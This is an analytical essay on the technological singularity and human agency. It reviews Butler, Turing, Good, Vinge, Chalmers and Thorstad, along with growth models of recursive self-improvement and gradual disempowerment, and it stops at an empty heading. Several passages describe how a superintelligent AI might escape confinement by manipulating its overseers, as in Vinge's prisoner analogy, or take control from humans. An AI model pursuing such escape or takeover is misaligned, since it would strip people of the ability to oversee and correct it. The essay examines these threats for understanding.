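# The AI singularity and human agency: must humans stay ahead of AI to avoid subordination?

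## The argument that humans must stay ahead of AI

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence improves so far and so fast that human affairs can no longer go on as before. Writers have discussed the prospect since the middle of the twentieth century, and a version of the worry behind it goes back to the 1860s. Some of them welcome it. Others fear that humans, once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet, would lose their say in what happens there, and they conclude that people must keep ahead of the machines they build. Their reasoning has four steps:

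1. AI will come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin, and it will do so quickly.
2. A party that is far more intelligent than another gains power over it.
3. Living under that power would destroy human agency, which is people's ability to form their own aims and to shape events by acting on them. This would be a grave loss even if the AI treated people well.
4. Humans must therefore stay ahead of AI.

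Step 1 is a forecast, which evidence about computers and research can support or weaken. Step 2 is a generalisation about power, which its defenders often support by pointing to how humans treat other animals. Step 3 is a value judgement, which no experiment could settle. Someone who accepts all three steps can still reject the conclusion, because it also assumes that staying ahead is possible and that nothing else would protect human agency equally well.

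### Where the argument comes from

The oldest source of this argument is Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter published in 1863 under the name Cellarius in the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. Writing four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as the dominant one on earth, and answered that people were building their successors themselves. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to humans played the role that natural selection played among animals. The pocket watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler wrote that engineers were steadily giving machines more power to regulate themselves, that this power would one day be to machines what intellect had been to humans, and that "in the course of ages" people would find themselves "the inferior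 race".

The letter is comic in places (Butler looks forward to courtship between steam engines), but it seriously describes how machines might gain power over people. In Butler's account, they do so because people come to depend on them and more people every day spend their working lives tending them, not because the machines outwit anyone. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He added that if society could not bring itself to do this, that proved the servitude had already begun.

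Alan Turing (1951) reached a similar conclusion by arguing from machines' greater intelligence in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. Most of the lecture describes how to build a fairly simple machine with a memory and a random element, then teach it through signals for pleasure and pain. At the end, Turing considered what would follow if such machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken, since people would have plenty to do in trying to keep their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. He did not expect them to keep up for long. The machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", they would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. Turing concluded that people should "therefore" expect the machines to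 take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler developed the ideas of his letter. He gave no further argument for why greater intelligence would lead to control over humans.

The reason to expect AI to advance very quickly came from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for this process, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. Good concluded that the first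 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A book extract in Gizmodo points out that quotations of Good nearly always omit this proviso and the opening sentence of his paper, in which he claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early. The proviso matters because it makes human control depend on advice from the machine that people want to control. The opening sentence conflicts with step 4, because Good wanted people to hurry towards a machine that would surpass them. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

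Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, drew a less comforting conclusion from Good's reasoning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good at length and objected that such a machine would no more be anyone's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

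Vinge gave two arguments against the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under control. First, he thought physical confinement would fail. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house, with limited access to outside information, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely find some "helpful advice" to give the masters that would incidentally lead to freedom. Second, he argued that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than a machine without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous model. He thought competition would also defeat any ban, because a government that forbade an advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

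He thought extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and invited his readers to think of the different ways humans relate to animals. He did not propose that people stay ahead. He thought they still had some freedom to choose the starting conditions, as someone who triggers an avalanche may have some choice of where it begins. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the weeks after the event. In his one real argument for step 2, the one about confinement, he assumes that the captive wants to leave and that the jailers act on its advice.

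These authors share much of their reasoning but reach very different conclusions. Butler called for the machines to be destroyed, Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon, and Vinge doubted that anyone would get to choose whether one was built.

### Superintelligence and the three singularities

Good's ultraintelligent machine is now usually called a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, trace the newer term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition covers scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. They complain that writers use "superintelligence" interchangeably with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), an AI able to do any cognitive task that a human can. The distinction matters here because an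 AI that only equals a competent person does not provide the wide margin that step 1 describes.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) described a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For this debate, he proposed measuring intelligence only by what a system does. Whether the machine is conscious or truly understands anything is then irrelevant to the debate, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. Chalmers also divided the forecast into premises that can be tested one by one.

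"Singularity" is harder to define because at least three groups of writers use it differently. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into schools, one associated with Vinge, one with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and one with Good.

Vinge gave the term "singularity" its present meaning, the moment when beings more intelligent than humans appear. He thought this could happen in four ways: through a single computer, a network of computers together with its users, a close coupling of people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He held that after that moment people must discard their models of the future. In a 1983 magazine article, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he likened the transition to the space-time at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken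 decades earlier of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge read him as thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intellect essential.

In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, reproduced by The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil described the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". According to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), he based this prediction on the idea that information technology grows exponentially and at a predictable rate. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected humans to combine their brain power with that of computers, so the resulting superhuman intelligence would be partly human.

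The third use is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls this the core sense of the word and distinguishes it from a loose sense (rapid technological change with unpredictable results) and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

Yudkowsky argued mainly that the moderate versions of these ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. Extending today's curve of computing power to predict what machines will do by 2099 contradicts the strong form of Vinge's thesis, which holds that nobody can predict the acts of a mind greater than their own. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's, because progress would depart from the old curve once machines did the research. The conflict affects the argument that humans must stay ahead of AI. On Kurzweil's view, people can date the change in advance and may become part of what surpasses them, so a contest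 between humans and AI makes less sense. If Vinge is right about prediction, nobody can say with confidence whether the new minds would rule humans, or how well they would do so.

In this argument, "singularity" should mean only an intelligence explosion and the break in human affairs that people expect to follow it, because the four steps require nothing more. Transpolitica lists a usage that defines the singularity as the fall of humans to second place, after which their fate depends on AI as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Under that definition, anyone who grants that a singularity is coming also grants that intelligence brings power, without having seen an argument for it.

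### What people would lose

Human agency can be individual, as when a person changes careers, or collective, as when a town votes to close a road. Humans are subordinate to AI when AI systems determine what happens to them and they cannot overrule or replace those systems. Both conditions are necessary. An autopilot determines much of what happens to an aircraft's passengers, but nobody on board is subordinate to it, because the pilot can switch it off and the airline can buy another.

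People easily mistake agency for other good things that often come with it, such as welfare. A well-kept house cat has welfare but almost no agency. It eats regularly, sleeps somewhere warm and sees a vet when it is ill. Its owners decide where it lives, whether it breeds and, often, when it dies. The cat can refuse food or scratch a chair, but it has no way to change the arrangement.

Butler imagined the same condition for people. Humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably be better off under its "beneficent rule" than in their present wild state, since people on the whole treat their animals with great kindness. He still called the result slavery. A reader who cares only about welfare has no reason to object to such a future and will reject step 3. This is a respectable position, and some who hold it would deliberately give authority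 to a benevolent AI.

One reply is that running one's own life has a value that comfort cannot replace, which is a matter of conviction. A more practical reply is that a creature without agency keeps its comforts only as long as its owner provides them. Butler's own reasoning illustrates the danger. He expected the machines to be kind because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He then conceded that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own. If they did, the reason he gave for their kindness would be gone, and the humans in his story would have no way to make the machines stay kind.

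Economic usefulness is also distinct from agency, since a person can be of no use to an economy and still help govern it. A retired voter may do no work that any employer would pay for, but she still has agency. Most of it is collective, because she and millions of others can vote out the government that pays her pension. It is uncertain whether this would hold if AI did nearly all the work, because today's pensioners live in states that still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and that need restrains governments in ways that voting alone may not.

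Suppose a minister signs whatever his experts draft. The law gives him the decision, but if he lacks the knowledge to question a draft, has no other advisers and could not run the department without these experts, then the experts make the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how a whole society could end up in the minister's position. People and institutions pass consequential decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or more reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. People could then keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

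A second minister might also sign every draft because the drafts are good, but still be able to send one back or dismiss its author. The two ministers' files would look the same. A rule that a human must approve every AI decision therefore does not by itself show that humans are deciding anything.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a sensible standard for meaningful agency. Under it, people need a practical ability, exercised through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not need to supervise every action of a machine or understand every component.

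### Disempowerment without extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki list human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as three possible outcomes of dangerous AI. They define disempowerment as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic mechanism for regaining it. People might still survive in large numbers and live in material comfort. This could happen without a war or disaster, as consequential authority passes to AI systems and human agency erodes until people can no longer restore it.

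The definition has two parts, and the second does most to separate disempowerment from ordinary reliance on machines. Delegation does not amount to disempowerment, nor does dependence, nor even an interruption of control that later ends. To keep the parts distinct the paper uses two quantities. H(t) stands for the effective influence that humans have at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q stands for the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss of agency, given that some specified hazardous process F is under way. If E is the event of permanent loss, then

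Q = 1 − P(E | F).

H and Q can differ. People under a military occupation have little influence over their affairs, so H is low, but they may have a fair chance of recovering it. The opposite case is more troubling for AI. A society might still decide most things for itself while gradually dismantling the institutions and skills it would need to change course later. H would be high and Q low, and people looking only at their present freedoms would see little wrong.

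The same framework shows an error in some estimates of risk. The total probability of an existential outcome is the probability of one that comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe plus the probability of one that comes without. Gradual disempowerment may belong wholly to the second category, so an estimate that includes only catastrophes could leave it out entirely, because it implicitly treats the second probability as zero.

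None of this shows how likely disempowerment is. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimate, describe H as an orientation and not a calibrated scale, and insist that evidence of a severe loss is not enough to show that the loss is permanent. Their definition also leaves open how influence is distributed among people, so it doesn't settle whether "humanity" would still have its influence if a few owners of AI systems directed everything and the remaining billions directed nothing. They note that any such assessment depends on judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who thinks most people already have very little say over civilisation's course will find the loss smaller than someone who looks at what people can do together.

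### Three meanings of staying ahead

"Staying ahead" in step 4 can mean being more capable than AI, remaining useful alongside it, or remaining in charge of it. These aims call for different policies.

Staying ahead of AI most literally means remaining more capable than it. Turing's intellectuals, struggling to keep up with the standard set by machines, have this aim, as did Stephen Hawking in his 2001 warning and Elon Musk in his remark about humans becoming house cats. The aim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If AI will far exceed human intelligence, humans as they are now cannot remain more capable than it. Either something must stop AI from advancing that far, or humans must change.

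Remaining useful is a more modest goal and may matter a great deal to people's incomes and self-respect, but it does not prevent subordination. In Butler's letter, the machines depend on humans to feed them and help them reproduce, yet he calls the humans slaves. Horses were also most useful to people when they were worked hardest. The retired voter shows that people can have agency without being useful, although usefulness may help to protect it.

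The aim that directly rules out subordination is for people to remain in charge, which means being able to overrule or replace the AI systems that affect them. They do not need to be more capable than those systems to do this. A patient is usually far less capable than her surgeon at everything that matters in the operating theatre, but she is still in charge in this sense. She decides whether to have the operation and what it is for, and she can ask for a second opinion or choose another surgeon. She can do none of this under anaesthetic, but others then protect her interests: the surgeon's colleagues in the room, a hospital that can dismiss him, a licensing body and the courts.

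The surgeon example refutes the claim that whoever is less capable must be subordinate. It does not show that people could stay in charge of a superintelligence, which might lack several of the restraints on a surgeon. Other equally skilled surgeons can tell the patient or a court when he has made a mistake. He can explain the operation in terms she can follow. He needs the hospital, the nurses and his licence, and he has no larger plans that conflict with hers. Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, lacks nearly all of these restraints. The dispute is therefore about whether arrangements that work between a layman and an expert would also work across a gap as wide as that between a mouse and a human, which nobody has tried.

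In this sense, the conclusion becomes "humans must remain in charge of AI", and greater capability is one of several proposed ways to achieve that. A person may accept the goal but think the race for higher intelligence is a poor way to reach it. Others may doubt that anything except matching the machines would work for long. Vinge had roughly this worry about rules and confinement.

The AI systems of most concern in late 2026 are agents, which choose intermediate steps towards a goal, act through external tools, examine the result and continue without a person's approval at each stage. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, warn that success on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or execution, and that a system with broad permissions may still do badly on long tasks. They do not assume that anyone will build an AGI, and they note that many catastrophic scenarios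 depend on capabilities that no one has yet demonstrated. They also argue that control can become difficult before AI surpasses humans in every field, because more limited systems can cause the same trouble if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane wrote in 2025 that no existing architecture displayed a capacity for autonomous self-improvement, and that generative AI was still narrow AI, confined to precise tasks. Both judgements describe the systems of that year, and checking whether they still hold requires the 2026 record of AI's part in AI research.

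## What a singularity requires

The first step of the argument, the forecast that AI will quickly and greatly exceed human intelligence, joins a claim about what machines can reach to a claim about how fast they will get there. In dividing the forecast into premises, Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and he qualifies each of them with the words "absent defeaters":

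1. Human-level AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

Chalmers deliberately kept his time limits loose: "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

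A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, as would a general loss of interest in building AI or an effective ban. A natural ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would not count, because then nobody would have the capacity to begin with. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be little more than the claim that a singularity will come unless something prevents it.

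### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers supports premise 1 with two arguments. One concerns brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. Scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines, and an emulation of a human brain would behave as intelligently as the original. Anyone who rejects this argument must hold that the brain is more than a machine, that nobody will manage to emulate it, or that the emulation would not be intelligent.

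The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers gave this argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if evolution produced intelligence on almost no planets, any intelligent beings would still find that it had done so on theirs. Human existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce.

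Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because once a program or learning algorithm works, people can usually find ways to make it work better. Chalmers thinks that human-level AI would either come from an extendible method or help researchers to find one. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is already the highest possible, or that it is a local peak from which no easy path leads higher. Chalmers finds this implausible but does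 not claim to have ruled it out.

Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion, set out as a proof by induction. If each AI system can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed ratio, the sequence of systems will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. If the ratio is 10 per cent, for example, 49 generations are enough to multiply intelligence a hundredfold.

### The proportionality thesis

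The induction works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it might fail. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even compounded over endless generations, these gains would never raise intelligence more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

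His evidence for the thesis is brief. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. A gain of 10 per cent might therefore lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 per cent.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody of Good's reasoning. A superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not be able to make her pupils 10 per cent better as teachers, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good can add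 that an AI designer can change the machine's architecture, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. The parody shows that Good's reasoning is not enough without this fact about AI design, which needs its own evidence.

Some readers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers restated the argument without using the term. This version requires one capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, and other capacities that increase along with it. The second requirement matters for the fear of subordination, because an explosion in programming ability would not threaten human control if ability in science, strategy and warfare stayed the same. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly these capacities are correlated, but he expects enough of the correlations to hold for the result to be interesting.

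Chalmers thought that motives were the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors was against their own interests. Prinz (2013) suggested another obstacle in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*. He objected that Chalmers's reasoning, if sound, would show that a singularity had already happened. Superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds, so simulated people would outnumber all others, and people alive today are therefore probably simulated. The simulation's creators could be expected to destroy these people before they built a superintelligence of their own and became a threat.

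In his reply, Chalmers thought it likely that superintelligent beings would run most of their simulations unobserved, perhaps millions at a time, and collect statistics at the end. They could probably keep these simulations from endangering them. He added that he had claimed only that superintelligence will come absent defeaters, and destruction by one's creators is a defeater. The same answer covers Prinz's more ordinary suggestion that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy humanity first. The answer is sound, but it leaves open whether a singularity will actually happen, which depends on the chance of every defeater, and each of those must be estimated separately.

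### A model of self-improvement

The proportionality thesis describes generations of machines and does not mention how long each generation takes. A standard model from the economics of innovation includes time. Let A be AI capability and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^a / A^b

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as capability rises. If b is zero, the same effort produces a doubling in the same time, however advanced the technology already is. If b is greater than zero, each doubling requires more effort than the last.

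As long as humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies and governments can hire and equip researchers. Progress can continue at a steady rate if effort keeps rising, but it slows if effort levels off. Once AI does the research, E rises with A, because more capable AI supplies more effort. If E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b). When a exceeds b, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. When the two are equal, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. When b is larger, each doubling takes longer, even though AI does all the research.

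As an illustration rather than an estimate, if a is 1, b is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before: 12 months, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 and so on. The infinite series adds up to about 41 months, at which point A would be infinite. If b is 1.5 instead, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last, and the series has no finite sum.

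| b (with a = 1) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 14 years |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 75 years |

The case where b is zero corresponds to an older argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the process reaches its limit after four years.

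No real machine would become infinitely capable. The equation reaches infinity because it keeps the same exponents at every level of A and lets doublings become arbitrarily short. In the example with b at 0.5, the twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours. Finite energy and the laws of physics would break the pattern at some point, as Chalmers accepts. A similar forecast about population failed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a well-known 1960 model in which continued growth of this kind would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. The population rose quickly, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

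The failure of the infinite forecast does not show where growth will stop. Chalmers thinks the limits of intelligence lie far above the human level, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. If he is right, physical limits would prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense but could still allow a superintelligence.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

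David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and gives five reasons.

Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most defenders of the singularity expect faster growth. Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that the claim should start with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

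Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, the US drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was below one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, survived only because companies put in far more people and money. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

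Growth can also stall at a single bottleneck. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps but not the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

His fourth reason is that hardware has physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

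Finally, he argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

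Thorstad finds that Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis does not answer these doubts. The Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill in design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections succeed, and they leave the thesis with little support, though they do not show that it is false.

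The other work Thorstad criticizes is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates how fast intelligence rises by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence increases. In the growth model, this amounts to setting a to 1 and b to zero. On Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

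Bostrom based his assumption on Moore's law, which he read as regular doubling under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, as the semiconductor figures show, and that doubling transistors does not double intelligence. Bostrom also mentions larger training datasets, faster hardware and refinements to the first brain emulation. Thorstad accepts that these would bring improvements but sees no reason to think the improvements would add up to an explosion. He says the suggestion that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence merely restates the hope it is supposed to support.

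### Growth despite diminishing returns

Thorstad is right that b is greater than zero, but an explosion requires only that b be smaller than a. He warns that even slightly diminishing returns would become severe when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, but once AI does the research, research effort compounds over the same rounds. In the example with b at 0.5, returns diminish strongly, yet each doubling still takes less time than the last. Evidence that ideas become harder to find is therefore not enough to determine whether an explosion would occur unless we also know how much research effort grows in response.

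An explosion driven by research alone requires the ratio a/b to be above 1. When progress is steady while effort rises, this ratio equals the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of effort, so one can calculate it from the historical record.

The semiconductor record that Thorstad cites gives a ratio well above that. Between 1971 and 2014, capacity that doubled every two years would have doubled about 21 times. Effort rose about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, so the ratio is about 5. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with returns far above the threshold. This doesn't show that AI research has a similar ratio, and research on chip design can't by itself produce a chip factory.

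For the US economy as a whole, the ratio is much lower. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, take a figure of about 0.32 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If better technology did nothing except produce more research, growth would slow down. But an economy can also invest its output in more machines, including more computers to run AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu describe output as A × K^β, where A is now the productivity of the whole economy and K is its stock of capital, and they find that growth accelerates if

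a/b + β > 1.

If twice as much capital produces twice as much output, β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth would still accelerate with β as low as about 0.68, so diminishing returns to research need not rule out accelerating growth. This result depends on AI being able to substitute for human labour across most or all of the economy, and it concerns output, not intelligence. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year.

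Thorstad's last reason, that intelligence rises slowly with computing power, raises a harder question about what A measures. If A is the number of transistors, the ratio for semiconductors is about 5. If A is something like a chess rating, which rises by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of computing power, the same history looks like slow progress that takes increasing resources. Chalmers had already noted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

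In the growth model, the feedback runs through research effort, which suggests measuring AI progress by how much it increases research effort rather than by skill ratings such as those in chess. If better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. They may still do less than twice as much useful work, because copies of one system share its training and blind spots, and some research has to happen in sequence. This lowers a, which may be high for the first hundred copies and low for the next million.

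Chalmers thinks the difference between a superintelligence and a very large number of human-level researchers might matter less than it appears. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Even if its methods of thinking were no better than theirs, it would be far more capable than any human. Speed and numbers might therefore be enough to justify the fear of subordination, if the work is the kind that more thinking can speed up.

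Defenders of the singularity can also argue for a weaker hypothesis than the one Thorstad denies. It predicts only a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, and does not require growth to accelerate through many orders of magnitude. If a is 1 and b is 1.1, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, but capability still rises a thousandfold in 14 years. Governments might find such a period almost as hard to manage as an intelligence explosion.

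The weaker hypothesis is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions. Bostrom's fear that a single AI project could gain control of the world depends on that project moving much faster than everyone else. Thorstad points out that slower progress gives rivals time to compete and people time to respond. Anyone who defends only the weaker hypothesis therefore needs another reason to think that humans would lose control.

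### Scarce chips and slow experiments

AI research needs computers for testing ideas and training new systems, as well as researchers, and better AI does not automatically bring more computers. This matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve by finding better algorithms, without additional chips. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns, based on the rate at which research has improved AI algorithms. In terms of the growth model, the evidence for software is compatible with a ratio above 1 but does not establish it. This evidence concerns a technology much closer to AI than drugs or crops are.

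They also consider two bottlenecks: training an AI system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power.

Long training runs limit the speed of an explosion without necessarily preventing one. If every doubling in the illustrative case with b at 0.5 needs a new training run of at least three months, the first five doublings still follow the original schedule and take about 34 months. After that, capability doubles every three months. It no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but a thousandfold gain still takes only about 49 months, compared with 40 on the original schedule. If the shortest possible run took a year, growth would never accelerate.

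Scarce computing power is a more serious problem, because it can lower the ratio itself. Suppose that effort depends on both AI labour and chips for experiments, and that the supply of chips is fixed. If effort grows as labour to the power 0.6, the effective value of a falls from 1 to 0.6, still above the 0.5 needed for acceleration. If the power is 0.4, a falls below b and progress slows. If extra thinking could not replace experiments at all, effort would reach a ceiling set by the chips, and growth would slow from that point for any b above zero.

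The limit depends heavily on how far more of one task can compensate for less of another. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with a calculation for a whole economy, in which machines perform nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost while the remaining tenth still needs scarce inputs. If tasks cannot compensate for one another at all, output rises at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm. With a moderate degree of substitution, within the range that economists have estimated for labour and capital, it rises a hundredfold. In both cases, the gain happens only once. Bottlenecks of this kind could therefore allow an enormous jump in capability, but they would prevent the endless acceleration in the simple model. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this calculation less than on their other arguments, partly because it treats the input to automated tasks as unlimited.

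Eth and Davidson think researchers could find ways around both bottlenecks. According to *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, improvements in algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A laboratory with better algorithms could therefore run more experiments on the same chips and finish each training run sooner. This is a good reply if the experiments that matter stay the same size. It is weaker if an improvement's value is apparent only in the largest systems, because each advance in AI then increases the compute needed for the next decisive experiment.

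In a second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden turn the growth model into a simulation. It includes the returns to software research (which correspond to a/b), the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the diminishing returns to many researchers working in parallel, and the distance between current software and the best that is possible. That distance limits how far an explosion could go, however high the returns are. In the illustrative case with b at 0.5, software that could become only 32 times more efficient would reach its limit after about 34 months, while the doublings were still getting shorter. A laboratory could then run 32 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. This efficiency gain does not show whether the laboratory would be anywhere near a system as far above humans as humans are above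 mice.

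## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In the growth model, an intelligence explosion depends on how much research effort AI adds as it improves and on how quickly further progress gets harder. By the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies were publishing figures on AI's part in their own research. People who cite these figures often run together three claims:

- automation: AI does much of the work of AI research
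- speed-up: AI makes that research faster
- self-amplification: each gain in capability speeds up research enough to bring about a larger one

An intelligence explosion requires AI progress to amplify itself, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next. A laboratory could automate all its programming and still not speed up, if its researchers then had to wait for chips to run their experiments. AI could also double the pace of research once, without increasing it further for years.

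### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

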